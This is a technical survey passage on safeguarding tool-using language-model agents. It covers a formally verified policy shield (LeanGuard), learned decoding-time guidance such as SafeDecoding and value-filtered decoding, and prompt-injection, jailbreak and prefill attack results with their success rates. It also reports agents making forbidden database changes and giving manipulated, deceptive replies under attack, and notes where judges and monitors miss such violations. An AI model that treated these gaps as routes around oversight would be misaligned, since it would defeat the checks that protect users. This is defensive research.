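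The error condition covers missing data. Suppose a rule prohibits email to anyone on a block list, and the list fails to load. A program that treated the list as empty would not find the recipient on it and would send the email. LeanGuard treats the failed lookup as an error and denies the call.

Sankar and colleagues define what each of these rules means in a temporal logic, separately from the program that evaluates them, and prove that the program's answer matches that definition for every policy and every possible history. So whenever LeanGuard allows a call, the call satisfies the formula above. The proof rules out mistakes such as a "since" operator that examines the wrong stretch of history. Lean checks the proof once, when the authors build the policy, so LeanGuard does not need a new proof for each call.

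The theorem does not cover the translation from the manual into Lean. The translation for a shop, an airline and a telecom company took 45 rules in 583 lines and covers 43 tools. A language model drafted the rules and people corrected them. Two of the finished rules are stricter than the original manuals.

### Evidence and coverage

A correct decision protects the outside world only if the facts behind it are true and every consequential call goes through the check. LeanGuard takes its facts from the application's database, so a message claiming that the customer has already agreed has no effect. Consent must come from a trusted confirmation screen and covers one exact action, once, in the current state of the database. If the user approves $200 for Ana, the assistant can't send her $250 or make the payment twice.

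LeanGuard also records each call before running it. If the connection then drops, the agent can't repeat a single-use payment while the outcome is unknown.

The proof does not cover turning a free conversation into a record of consent. In some of the experiments, a language model stood in for the confirmation screen, and some of its records were wrong. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) argues more generally that the value of monitoring depends as much on what the trace contains as on the range of rules the language allows. For example, a rule that money may go only to accounts the user has named is useless if the trace doesn't record where an account number came from.

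Checking all of an agent's actions is easiest when one program executes all the tools, because its developer can put the check in that program. The check then misses only tools that run on a provider's servers and anything the agent does by another route, such as by using a password it holds.

General-purpose tools are harder to check because the text of a shell command, even when the shield inspects it, doesn't reveal everything the command will do. LeanGuard denies calls whose effects it can't determine. In its security tests it stopped 5,792 calls for this reason, and almost half were general shell commands. AgentSpec lets a programming agent run code and checks that code for dangerous patterns. But a condition that looks for `os.system("rm")`, one of Wang and colleagues' examples, will miss a program that deletes the file in another way. An operator who wants LeanGuard's guarantee has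 to give up general-purpose tools or describe their effects precisely.

### Forbidden calls and unsafe behavior

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on τ²-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a telecom company. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 tasks under three conditions: no guard, a guard that reported only that a call had not run, and a guard that also returned the failed rules and a hint.

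| | Unguarded | Bare denial | Denial with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls executed | at least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Task success | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Episodes flagged by a model judge | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| Calls blocked | none | 983 | 719 |
| Denied actions later carried out properly | none | 34 | 48 |

The zeros in the first row follow from the design, because the same rules define which calls are forbidden and block them. The 33 is more informative. These calls changed the database in 28 of the 1,390 unguarded episodes, and the true count may be higher because the researchers could not check consent afterward.

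Two other guards made no statistically significant difference to the share of episodes with an executed violation. That share was 2.0% without a guard, 1.6% with ToolSafe, which uses a trained model to check calls, and 2.6% with Progent, which restricts the agent's privileges by rule.

Not all of the 1,702 calls that LeanGuard blocked would have done damage. While 338 were attempts to change data without the customer's confirmation, more than 500 were calls to tools the agent had no permit for, mostly from telecom agents trying to operate functions on the customer's own phone.

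The loss of task success under bare denial is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007), but the smaller loss with feedback could be (p = 0.21). The loss may be larger in retail than it is overall, since retail success fell by 7.9 percentage points even with feedback. When the researchers ran one model four times on a standard set of test tasks, its retail success fell from 86.9% to 75.0%.

The judge, the largest of the five Qwen models, compared the agents' actions with the original manuals, including passages that the Lean rules leave out. It still flagged 5.6% of episodes under bare denial, although no forbidden call had run.

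Across the two guarded conditions, the judge flagged 182 calls, all of which LeanGuard had allowed. It flagged 71 over the customer's consent, although LeanGuard held a matching confirmation for the action. For another 37, the judge lacked facts from the company's records, such as that a customer was abroad when the agent switched on roaming. Another 69 involved conduct that no Lean rule covers, such as handing a customer over to a human too early, and the last five only read data. The flagged episodes therefore include errors by the judge, faulty records of consent and gaps in the rules.

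Judges also overlook violations. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran other agents on the airline and retail tasks and found 11 episodes in which human annotators confirmed that the agent had changed data when it should have refused. In one, the agent canceled a reservation in violation of the policy, and the conversation ended politely. A model judge passed 10 or 11 of these episodes, depending on the setup, even when it had the policy document. A stronger judge passed six without the document and none with it, but with the document it also failed most of the episodes in which the agent had acted correctly.

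Im also used a simple program that checked only whether the task called for a change to the database and whether one had occurred. It caught all 11. The program must be given the right outcome in advance, which a benchmark supplies but a real service usually can't. The share of LeanGuard episodes that a judge flags could therefore be too low as well as too high.

### Attacks under read-only permissions

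Sankar and colleagues also tested LeanGuard on DTap, a benchmark that attacks agents through the user's prompt (direct attacks) or through text in tool results (indirect attacks). In these tests, LeanGuard required explicit permission for every effect of a tool call, and the researchers allowed the agents only to read the customer's own records and public data.

The guard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9% and that of indirect attacks from 22.3% to 3.8%. Success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because an agent that may only read can't book a flight, place a trade or send an email. In travel, finance and legal work, the success rates for direct attacks and ordinary tasks both fell to zero. Any guard that blocked all changes would have had the same result in those areas, and Sankar and colleagues call the zero attack rates an upper bound on the protection.

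The telecom tasks rarely required changes, and the guard barely affected success on ordinary tasks, which was 75.1% without it and 75.3% with it. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. This is good evidence for removing permissions that a task doesn't need, but it doesn't show that the policy can distinguish a legitimate change from a malicious one, since the agents had permission for neither.

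Even with these restrictions, 289 attacks succeeded. LeanGuard allowed no tool calls that changed anything in any of them, and no calls at all in 158. The agents caused harm through what they wrote, by misstating a bill, asking customers for passport details under a false pretext, or giving a manipulated diagnosis. All 289 are consistent with the theorem, which covers tool calls but not messages to the user. In customer service and travel, attacks that needed only a written reply succeeded 41.0% of the time without LeanGuard and 30.2% with it.

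### Feedback and proved repairs

On τ²-bench, agents often repeated the same call after a bare denial. They did so less with feedback, and more often met the missing requirement, for instance by looking up the customer, before carrying out the action. They did this for 9.1% of denied actions with feedback and 5.5% with bare denial. Task success was also higher with feedback for four of the five models. The largest model did worse, at 71.2% instead of 75.9%, but the feedback can't explain most of the difference, because 35 of the 43 tasks it solved only under bare denial involved no denial in the feedback run.

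LeanGuard can also look for a corrected call itself. Given the proposed arguments x, it searches a short list of alternatives for an x′ such that

EditOK(x, x′) ∧ allow(c with x′ in place of x)

EditOK defines which changes preserve the user's intent. If the assistant has sent Ana $300 today and proposes another $250, the search could return `transfer(Ana, 200)`, as long as EditOK accepts a smaller amount. Lean proves that the policy allows the new call.

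Sankar and colleagues ran this search on the 1,613 policy denials recorded on τ²-bench. Only 252 were caused by argument values. Fixing the rest would have required a different tool, an earlier step, the customer's approval or no call at all. The search found a proved repair for 88 of the 252, in a median time of 2 milliseconds. Of these repairs, 64 sent a refund to the original payment method.

Because the search ran after the episodes had ended, no agent received a repair. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent had later found the same correction itself, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. The repairs may therefore be useful, though agents that can correct their own calls may also be better at the task. The proof also shows only that a repaired call is permitted, not that it meets the user's need. If Ana needs $250 to pay a bill today, a repair could still transfer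 $200, which obeys the cap but doesn't cover the bill, unless whoever wrote EditOK anticipated this.

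## The case for learned guidance: reweighting token probabilities

The attacks that got past LeanGuard caused harm through misleading messages. Nobody has written a specification for misleading prose, but people often recognize it, and a classifier can learn from examples they label. The main argument for learned guidance is that it can address harms of this kind.

*DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a sentence that begins "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". The next word could be "her", which leads toward violence, or "his", as in "his coat and left". No list of banned words could include "her". But a language model trained on toxic comments gives "her" a higher probability than "his", and guidance can use that difference to make "her" less likely.

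Yang and Klein (2021) explain in *FUDGE* which requirements suit rules. A program that writes verse can guarantee the meter by never choosing a word that breaks it, because it can check immediately whether each word fits. This doesn't work for topic or formality, which depend on the text as a whole. The assistant's cap rule is like meter in this respect, while "be discreet" is like formality.

Supporters also argue that a graded signal does less damage to ordinary answers than a block. In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) compared defenses against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot comply with harmful requests. One defense had the model check its own reply and substituted a stock refusal if the model found the reply harmful. On MT-Bench, which grades answers to ordinary requests from 1 to 10, this defense lowered Llama 2's score from 6.38 to 1.31, probably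 because the check kept flagging harmless answers. With their own method, which shifts token probabilities, Llama 2 scored 6.07. Another model, Vicuna, scored 6.48 with the self-check and 6.63 with their method, so blocking does not always lower scores this much.

### The value function

To guide a model while it writes, a program needs a score for unfinished text. The value function V provides one, on the assumption that the base model writes the rest:

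V(x, y₁ … yₜ) = P(finished output is safe | x, y₁ … yₜ)

Suppose a stranger asks the email assistant why Ana missed a meeting. The assistant has written "Ana couldn't come because of an", and the base model is choosing among three tokens.

| Next token | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| oncology | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| appointment | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| earlier | 0.1 | 0.95 |

After "oncology", the email will probably reveal that Ana is ill, though it could still continue with "conference". "Appointment" is much safer, but the model might add "at the oncology clinic". One could estimate these values by letting the base model finish the email a thousand times from each token and calculating the fraction that are safe. The value before the choice is the average of the three tokens' values, weighted by the tokens' probabilities: 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.415.

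The probabilistic shields described earlier also score risk, but their scores are based on the safest possible behavior from each point on, while the value function's are based on the base model's usual behavior. A low value therefore means that harm is likely, even if it is still easy to avoid.

### Deriving the tilt

A program could always pick the token with the highest value, but the assistant would then write whatever was safest, whether or not it made sense. Guidance therefore also penalizes departures from the base model. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when a new distribution q equals the base distribution p and grows as q favors tokens that p made unlikely:

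KL(q‖p) = Σ q(z) ln(q(z) / p(z))

The sum runs over all possible next tokens z. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, look for the q that gives the best trade-off between value and divergence. In a form equivalent to theirs, q should maximize

Σ q(z)V(z) − (1/λ) KL(q‖p)

where V(z) is the value after adding token z. The number λ sets how much divergence a gain in value can justify. Multiplying by λ, which doesn't change the best q, and combining the sums gives

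Σ q(z) ln(p(z)e^(λV(z)) / q(z))

Now let Z be the sum of p(z)e^(λV(z)) over all tokens, and let q\*(z) = p(z)e^(λV(z)) / Z. The expression then equals

ln Z − KL(q‖q\*)

The first term doesn't depend on q. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when q = q\*. The unique best choice is therefore the tilted distribution:

q\*(z) ∝ p(z) · exp(λV(z))

At λ = 0, the reweighted distribution is the same as the base model's. At λ = 2, the three tokens in the example get weights of 1.04, 1.21 and 0.67, which rescale to probabilities of 36%, 41% and 23%. The expected value rises from 0.415 to 0.66, and the quantity being maximized is 0.54. Removing "oncology" altogether would raise the expected value to 0.92, but the larger divergence from the base model would reduce the maximized quantity to 0.31. The optimum at λ = 2 therefore leaves "oncology", the risky token, with a 36% probability.

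A larger λ lowers the probability of "oncology" further, but it falls below 1% only near λ = 7.6 and never reaches zero, because an exponential is always positive. The final risk is lower than these figures suggest, since the program also tilts every later token. If the assistant does write "oncology", the next tilt makes "conference" more likely.

### From GeDi to SafeDecoding

Researchers used learned scores this way before anyone had worked out this derivation for single tokens. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) trained a small language model to write in two modes, such as toxic and nontoxic, depending on a code at the start of the text. For each candidate token, GeDi compares how likely the text would be in each mode and uses Bayes' rule to turn the comparison into a probability that the text is of the desired kind. It raises this probability, which serves as the score, to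 a power greater than 1, multiplies it by the base model's probability, and drops some of the lowest-scoring tokens. The comparison also cancels out whatever the two modes share, so a guide trained on positive and negative movie reviews could make book passages more cheerful without making them sound like reviews.

In FUDGE, the score predicts whether the finished text will have the desired property. Yang and Klein trained a classifier on the beginnings of texts, each labeled by whether the complete text had that property. This lets FUDGE prepare for a requirement several words ahead. In one couplet, the tenth syllable had to rhyme with "fear". After seven syllables, FUDGE wrote "pretty clear" instead of just "clear", which put the rhyme in the right place. FUDGE met the requirements for meter, rhyme and sentence ending in 44% of couplets, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model and none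 for the base model.

FUDGE multiplies each token's probability by the classifier's prediction, which is equivalent to tilting with the score ln V and λ = 1. In the example, this would leave "oncology" at 34%. But if the predictions were exact at every step, then by Bayes' rule FUDGE would produce only safe emails, in the same proportions as the base model does. Any email that mentioned oncology would then be harmless. Yang and Klein cannot guarantee this, because the classifier only approximates the true probability and FUDGE considers only the 200 most likely tokens.

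DExperts gets its score from two language models, an expert trained on harmless comments and an anti-expert trained on toxic ones. With p⁺ and p⁻ as their probabilities, the new distribution is

q(z) ∝ p(z) · (p⁺(z) / p⁻(z))^α

DExperts is a tilt with the score ln(p⁺/p⁻) and strength α. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-2 10,000 harmless prompts and generated 25 continuations of each. DExperts reduced the chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic from 52.0% to 12.8%, compared with 21.7% for GeDi. Perplexity, which measures how improbable another model finds the text, rose from 25 to 32 with DExperts and to 60 with GeDi. Human raters found the DExperts text as fluent as GPT-2's. Training on about 650 toxic comments, which took three minutes on one graphics processor, was enough to match GeDi's toxicity. This supports the claim that a modest number of examples can replace a rule.

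The next methods took their scores from reward models, which had become a standard tool for training chatbots. A reward model learns from pairs of replies to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. Training minimizes

−ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

where σ converts the difference between the two rewards r into a probability. Mudgal and colleagues use such a model in controlled decoding, where the score is the expected reward of the finished reply if the base model continues. If the reward is 1 for safe replies and 0 for all others, this expectation is the value function defined above.

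Reweighting single tokens in this way did little to improve helpfulness and harmlessness in the tests. Using the same score to choose between blocks of text worked much better. The program generated several blocks of up to 32 tokens each, kept the one with the highest score and repeated the process from there. Smaller blocks generally did worse. The weak point may have been the scorer, which picked the reply people preferred in 63% of test pairs, compared with 71% for the reward model it had learned from.

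Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, skip the separate value model. They apply the reward model directly to the text so far plus each of the k likeliest tokens, and add the result to the base model's own score for the token:

score(z) = LM(z) + w · r(text so far, z)

The simplest version picks the token with the highest total. ARGS raised the average reward of chat replies by 19.56%, although the same reward model guided the replies and measured the gain. GPT-4, as a separate judge, rated the ARGS reply at least as good in 64.33% of comparisons. When the weight w was too high, the replies became less coherent, and eventually even the reward fell. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a high weight favors immediate reward. A reward model trained on complete replies also has little basis for judging an unfinished one.

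Xu and colleagues designed SafeDecoding specifically for jailbreaks. They noticed that even when an attack made "Sure" the likeliest first token, words that begin a refusal, such as "Sorry", were still among the top candidates. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on its own refusals of 36 harmful requests, and used the difference between the copy's probability and the original's as the score:

q(z) ∝ p(z) + α(p_copy(z) − p(z))

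SafeDecoding adds the score instead of exponentiating it, and considers only tokens that both models rank highly. With α = 3, four attacks that had succeeded against Vicuna 88% to 100% of the time succeeded at most 4% of the time. The method changes only the first two tokens, since the opening usually determines whether the model refuses. But in 31 of 250 replies, the model began by refusing and then complied.

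### Training and running the scores

Value functions are easy to define, but training one takes a lot of labeled text. The direct method samples many outputs from the base model, labels each finished output, and trains the scorer to predict that label from every beginning of the output. The same beginning can lead to both safe and unsafe endings, so the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average label, which is the value. For the couplets, Yang and Klein sampled 10 million texts from GPT-2.

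Mudgal and colleagues also use the fact that the value before a token is the weighted average of the values after it, as in the calculation of 0.415. They train the scorer to satisfy

V(text so far) = Σ p(z) V(text so far, z)

and to match the actual reward at the end of the text. This method can learn from existing texts that the base model did not write, though it still needs the base model's probabilities. When the reward was simply the length of the reply, it gave less noisy predictions than the direct method.

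The scorer is separate from the language model, so developers can change or combine scores without retraining the model. In block-by-block tests, a scorer that Mudgal and colleagues had trained for one model also worked with a different model. Scoring requires extra computation for every token.

| Method | Extra work per token |
|---|---|
| GeDi, by Krause and colleagues | two passes of a smaller language model |
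| FUDGE, by Yang and Klein | a small classifier scores 200 candidates |
| DExperts, by Liu and colleagues | one pass each of the expert and the anti-expert |
| Controlled decoding, by Mudgal and colleagues | one call to the scorer |
| ARGS, by Khanov and colleagues | one reward-model call per candidate, usually 10 |
| SafeDecoding, by Xu and colleagues | one pass of the fine-tuned copy, for the first two tokens only |

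GeDi increased generation time from 0.060 to 0.095 seconds per token. An earlier method that repeatedly adjusted the model's internal state took 3.116 seconds. SafeDecoding added 3% to the time per token for Llama 2 and 7% for Vicuna. ARGS can require more computation than the table shows, since the ARGS baseline in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) scores 25 candidates per token.

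### Cheaper and more selective guidance

Recent work tries to reduce both the training and the number of interventions. *DIESEL* (Ganon, Zolfi and colleagues, 2024) avoids training a scorer. An operator describes unwanted topics in ordinary language, such as "violence and violent crimes". A small ready-made model converts these descriptions into vectors, and does the same for the reply so far with each candidate token added. The closer a candidate's vector is to that of an unwanted topic, the lower its score. If the candidates score about equally, DIESEL leaves the base model's ranking almost unchanged, and if they all score too low, it stops and refuses. The operator can update the topics quickly, but the scores depend on what a text is about, so a warning about a crime can score as low as instructions for committing one.

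Einbinder and colleagues still train a scorer, but a very small one that reads the base model's hidden states, the internal numbers the model has already computed for each token. A Llama model labeled the training replies as safe or unsafe, so the scorer may have learned that model's mistakes. They compare the score to a threshold instead of using it to reweight token probabilities, which lets them bound the rate of unnecessary interventions.

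Two other systems keep SafeDecoding's pair of models but mix them only when there are signs of danger. Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*, train only the smallest model in a family as the safety expert. An expert with 1.1 billion parameters, for example, guides Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion. At each token, the program measures how much the two models disagree:

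I = ½ Σ |p(z) − p_expert(z)|

The method adds I, its measure of disagreement between the base model and the expert, to a running total that decays over time, and intervenes only when the total passes a threshold. A brief disagreement over wording therefore has little effect, but sustained disagreement triggers an intervention. Before the reply starts, the base model rates how dangerous the prompt is, and this rating sets the expert's weight at 0.9 or 0.1. Shen and colleagues report better average safety than with SafeDecoding-based defenses. The method makes fewer changes to the text, but the expert still has to run at every token to detect disagreement.

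*SafeThinker* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) first sorts prompts with a small classifier, which sends clearly harmful ones to a fixed refusal and apparently harmless ones to a safety-trained copy of the model. For uncertain prompts, SafeThinker mixes the original model's and the copy's probabilities for each token, and uses only the copy's when the two diverge sharply. With Llama 3, SafeDecoding lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.56 to 5.80, while SafeThinker lowered it only to 6.39. With Qwen2.5, SafeDecoding scored slightly higher on MT-Bench (7.01 versus 6.92), but one jailbreak succeeded 14% of the time against it and never against SafeThinker.

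Guiding the model through this mixing is sometimes less effective than retraining it. Fang and colleagues also tested attacks in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's reply, so that the model is already complying when it starts to generate. When the attacker wrote ten tokens, 81.5% of attacks succeeded against undefended Llama 3, 3.3% against SafeThinker, and 0.6% against the safety-trained copy on its own.

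### Scores for reasoning steps and tool calls

An agent works in steps, and a score can apply to a whole step instead of a token. In *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of reward models, Wu (2025) distinguishes outcome models, which score a complete output, from process models, which score the individual steps. *ARMOR* (2025) applies a process model to safety. Before answering, the language model reasons about the strategy behind a prompt, then the user's intent, then whether an answer would be safe. At each stage it generates several candidate steps, and the process model picks the best one to continue from. Like block-by-block controlled decoding, this guides the model as it generates, but the steps are reasoning about a prompt, not tool calls.

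Some learned scores are used to judge tool calls. *ToolSafe* (2026) trains a model to predict, in order, whether the user's request is harmful, whether the proposed call is linked to a third-party attack, and whether the call is safe. The model's input is the request, the history and the proposed call, and the agent receives the result as feedback. According to *ToolSafe*, unsafe calls are hard to detect directly because the logs are complex and labeled examples are scarce. *ToolSafe* made no significant difference to violations in the LeanGuard tests.

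*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the shortage of examples by using a program to write pairs of agent histories. Both histories in a pair have the same context, but at the risky step the agent acts safely in one and unsafely in the other. The guard model therefore can't succeed by learning that certain contexts look suspicious. Training also adjusts the balance between safe and unsafe actions based on how accurately the model judges each, to reduce both false blocks and misses. On the benchmarks AgentDojo and AgentDyn, StepGuard cut the average success rate of attacks by 77.3% compared with no guard. If half of all attacks had succeeded before, about 11% would still succeed. The agents' task performance fell by only 2.8 points.

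These results show that a model can learn useful distinctions between tool calls from examples, but they aren't evidence that tilting works for agents. ToolSafe and StepGuard are judges, in the terms used for shields, because they evaluate a call after the agent has written it and don't change the agent's token probabilities.

### Why chat results may not transfer

The tests of token reweighting described here all used text, mostly chat replies and short continuations. In the test closest to a tool call, Fang and colleagues had models write harmless database queries. As with a tool call, a small mistake can make a query useless. Llama 3's score fell from 0.970 to 0.923 with SafeDecoding and to 0.929 with SafeThinker. These losses are small, but the test did not measure whether guidance prevents harmful queries.

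Guidance can adjust many token choices in a chat reply, so even small adjustments can add up. Einbinder and colleagues ran controlled decoding at λ = 0.2, which changes the odds between any two tokens by at most 22%. On one dataset, the share of harmless replies rose from 84% to 90.5%. On two others, the gains were 3.5 and 2.5 percentage points, small enough to be due to chance.

In a tool call, a few tokens can decide the action, such as the recipient and amount in `transfer(Ana, 250)`, and no later token can reverse the payment. Suppose the base model gives a dangerous recipient, with a value of 0.2, a probability of 99.9%, and a safe one, with a value of 0.95, a probability of 0.1%. At λ = 7.6, which nearly eliminated "oncology" in the earlier example, the dangerous recipient would still have a probability of 77%.

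Small changes also matter more in a payment than in an email, where replacing "appointment" with "earlier" does little harm. A score that slightly favors smaller transfers could change a $250 payment to $200 without breaking a rule or alerting the user.

The value function is harder to learn for an agent than for a chat model. In a chat, the base model writes everything that follows, so a developer can sample as many endings as needed. An agent's future also depends on what its tools return and what other people do, so the developer has to run the agent with real or simulated tools. Safety is also defined more broadly for agents. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents with separate scores for tool use, arguments, replies and task completion, treats safety as a property of the agent's whole sequence of actions.

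Finally, many closed models don't expose their token probabilities. When Liu and colleagues guided GPT-3 in 2021, OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the top 100 tokens. This was enough for DExperts to cut the chance of toxic text from 51.5% to 11.1%, but the method can't work if an interface returns no probabilities. Scorers that read hidden states need even deeper access. An operator without such access can still have the agent propose several complete tool calls and run only the one with the best score. Mudgal and colleagues got better results from choosing among blocks of tokens than from reweighting individual tokens, and a tool call is a natural block, but they tested this only on text. Choosing among calls also helps only if at least one of them is safe.

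## Which guarantees learned guidance can carry

Shields come with theorems. Learned guidance relies on a score fitted to examples, which can guarantee little when used for tilting. There are proven results for some newer methods that remove risky tokens outright or keep a running budget of harm. However, the proofs assume an exact score or an ideal search, and only some of the results hold in practice.

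### How small risks add up

Tilting never brings a token's probability to zero, so anything the base model might write remains possible. A 1% chance of a bad continuation may be tolerable in one chat reply, but an agent can face the same danger many times in one task. Suppose there are 50 occasions on which the base model would make a forbidden call, and that guidance misses 1% of such calls. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one is

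1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

Over 300 such calls, the chance of at least one miss is 95% if misses are independent. Real misses probably aren't, because a scorer that fails to detect one kind of theft will tend to fail on it every time. Fewer tasks would then contain a miss, but those that did would often contain several.

Keeping the chance of any miss over 50 independent calls below 1% requires a miss rate of at most about 0.02% per call. In the earlier email about Ana, the candidates for the next token were "oncology" (probability 0.7, value 0.2), "appointment" (probability 0.2, value 0.9) and "earlier" (probability 0.1, value 0.95). Tilting lowers the probability of "oncology" to 0.02% only when λ reaches about 13.

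Tilting can, in theory, guarantee an average. Einbinder and colleagues describe a version that recomputes λ at every token, making it just large enough for the average value of the next token to reach a chosen level c. They prove that if every step meets this condition, the finished output is safe with probability at least c. For c = 0.5, the example needs λ ≈ 0.72, which still leaves "oncology" with a probability of 58%, because the two safer tokens raise the average. Since tilting doesn't exclude any token, the text may reveal Ana's illness, and after that the condition can't be met because no choice of token can raise the average back to 0.5.

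### Removing low-value tokens

Value-filtered decoding, the method that Einbinder and colleagues propose, replaces the exponential with a cutoff. It removes every token whose value is below c and rescales the rest:

q(z) = p(z) / Z if V(z) ≥ c, and q(z) = 0 otherwise

Here Z is the total probability the base model gives to the remaining tokens. This is masking, with the value function determining which tokens to mask. The resulting distribution keeps the remaining tokens in their original proportions, so it has the smallest KL divergence from the base model's distribution of any that exclude the low-value tokens.

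With c = 0.5, the filter removes "oncology". "Appointment" rises to 67% and "earlier" to 33%, so "appointment" is still twice as likely as "earlier". If all three values had been above 0.5, the filter would have changed nothing, whereas tilting changes the probabilities whenever the values differ.

If the values are exact, filtered outputs are on average at least as safe as the base model's. Removing the lowest values from a set cannot lower its average, so filtering the choice of one token cannot lower the expected value of the resulting text. The values are defined for text that the base model completes without the filter, but the filter also applies to later tokens, and the same argument holds for each of them. Einbinder and colleagues prove this by working backward from the last token.

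The filter also guarantees that the chance of a safe ending is at least c. Every accepted token leaves text with a value of at least c, and filtering later tokens cannot lower that chance. The filter can run out of acceptable tokens only at the first token. After that, the text already has a value of at least c, and because this value is the average over the possible next tokens, at least one of them must also reach c.

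For a chat reply, the definitions imply more than this floor, because a finished reply has an exact value of 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is unsafe. Any threshold above zero would therefore remove the token that made the reply unsafe. An exact filter with c = 0.01 would let the assistant write "oncology" but then allow only harmless continuations, such as "conference", like a shield that permits every action from which a safe continuation exists. These results cover only text that the model writes by itself. In an agent's task, a tool result can lower the value after the filter has accepted a token, perhaps so far that no acceptable token remains.

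Einbinder and colleagues also bound the rate of unnecessary interventions, in which the filter changes an output that the base model would have finished safely. In the example, 41.5% of all emails are safe, including one in five of those that continue with "oncology". The filter with c = 0.5 prevents all of these safe "oncology" emails, which make up 0.7 × 0.2 / 0.415, or 34%, of the safe emails.

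In general, the share of safe outputs that the filter changes is at most

α(c) = c / (1 − c) · (1 − P) / P

where P is the share of the base model's outputs that are safe. (This is a simplified but equivalent form of their bound.) If P is 86%, the bound is 16% for c = 0.5 and 4% for c = 0.2.

The proof uses the odds of harm, (1 − V)/V, which change as the base model writes. Among outputs that end safely, these odds may rise or fall at each step but on average stay the same. Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability, states that such a quantity reaches k times its starting level with probability at most 1/k. For the value to drop below c, the odds of harm have to rise above (1 − c)/c. If the output was likely to be safe from the start, this threshold is many times the starting odds, so the value rarely drops that far. If c is higher than P, the bound exceeds 100% and is useless.

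### What calibration restores

In practice, the program has only a classifier's estimate of the value. If the classifier estimates 0.6 for "oncology", the filter keeps it, and none of the three proofs applies.

Calibration restores control of unnecessary interventions. The developer collects safe outputs from the base model on new prompts, records the lowest score that each one receives along the way, and sets c so that only a small share of them ever fall below it. With 860 safe outputs and a target of α = 5%, for example, c is the highest threshold that at most 42 of them fall below. If a new safe output comes from the same source, its lowest score is equally likely to take any rank among the others. The chance that the filter changes it is therefore at most 5%, averaged over possible calibration sets. (Developers can calibrate a judge that gates tool calls in a similar way.)

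The 5% limit holds for any scorer, even a random one, though a filter using random scores would catch few harmful outputs. Calibration uses only safe outputs, so it can't limit how many harmful ones the filter misses, and it doesn't restore the guaranteed minimum level of safety. In the experiments, the estimated probabilities were off by 13 to 20 percentage points on average. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flagged only 53% to 78% of harmful replies, depending on the dataset and on which quarter of the reply it scored.

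The rate of unnecessary interventions closely followed the chosen α. The next table shows the results for each setting on HH-RLHF, a set of chat prompts on which 84% of the base model's replies were harmless.

| Limit on unnecessary interventions (α) | Harmless replies | Helpful replies | Replies left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 50% | 83% |
| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 64% |
| 45% | 93.5% | 45% | 44% |
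| 65% | 96% | 43% | 31% |
| 85% | 96% | 42% | 13% |

The filter improved safety substantially only when the limit was loose enough to let it change a large share of the safe replies. These changes may be small, since a reply counts as changed if a single word differs. The loss of helpfulness is partly intended, because the model used to score helpfulness rated compliance with a harmful request as helpful.

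At α = 5%, the filter brought no measurable gain, even though it changed 17% of replies. At most about 4 percentage points of that were replies that were already safe (5% of the 84% that were safe), so the filter must have changed most of the harmful replies. The new versions were often harmful too, so the filter was evidently better at recognizing dangerous passages than at steering the model out of them. In one published example at a looser setting, filtering even made a safe reply unsafe. Asked about Molotov cocktails, the base model turned to legal alternatives, while the filtered reply began to describe what one consists of.

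The program also departs from the theory in how it samples. Scoring the whole vocabulary at every step would be slow, so it draws up to 40 tokens from the base model and keeps the first that scores at least c. If all 40 fail, it uses the one with the highest score. That token still scores below c, so the floor would no longer hold even if the scores were exact.

The fallback rate was below 10% in every setting except α = 85% on HH-RLHF, where it was about 70%. Varying the number of candidates from 10 to 80 had no clear effect on safety. For a tool call, an operator might prefer to stop the agent rather than use the fallback, since the best of 40 bad tokens could still complete a harmful transfer.

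### Sensitivity to errors in the values

Suppose that no estimated value is off by more than η. Einbinder and colleagues measure the damage by total variation distance, the most by which the errors can change the probability of any set of tokens. For tilting, they prove that this is at most

tanh(λη/2)

and that some distributions reach this limit. The function tanh rises from 0 toward 1 as its argument grows. With η = 0.1, the limit is 10% at λ = 2 but 57% at λ = 13, the strength needed to make "oncology" very rare. Not all of this change is harmful, since it includes shifts between two safe tokens.

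For filtering, only tokens near the threshold matter. Let M₊ be the base model's probability of tokens with values from c up to c + η, which errors can wrongly remove, and M₋ its probability of tokens less than c but no more than η below it, which errors can wrongly admit. The largest possible change is the greater of

M₊ / Z and M₋ / (Z − M₊ + M₋)

If no values lie near c, both are zero and the errors have no effect. For the example, the table gives the highest probability of "oncology" that errors of each size can cause.

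| Largest error in any value | Tilting with λ = 2 | Filtering with c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 70% |

Tilting gets steadily worse as the errors grow. Filtering is unaffected until the estimate for "oncology" reaches 0.5, and then the token returns with its full original probability. Filtering is therefore more robust than tilting where tokens are clearly safe or unsafe, but less robust where many are borderline.

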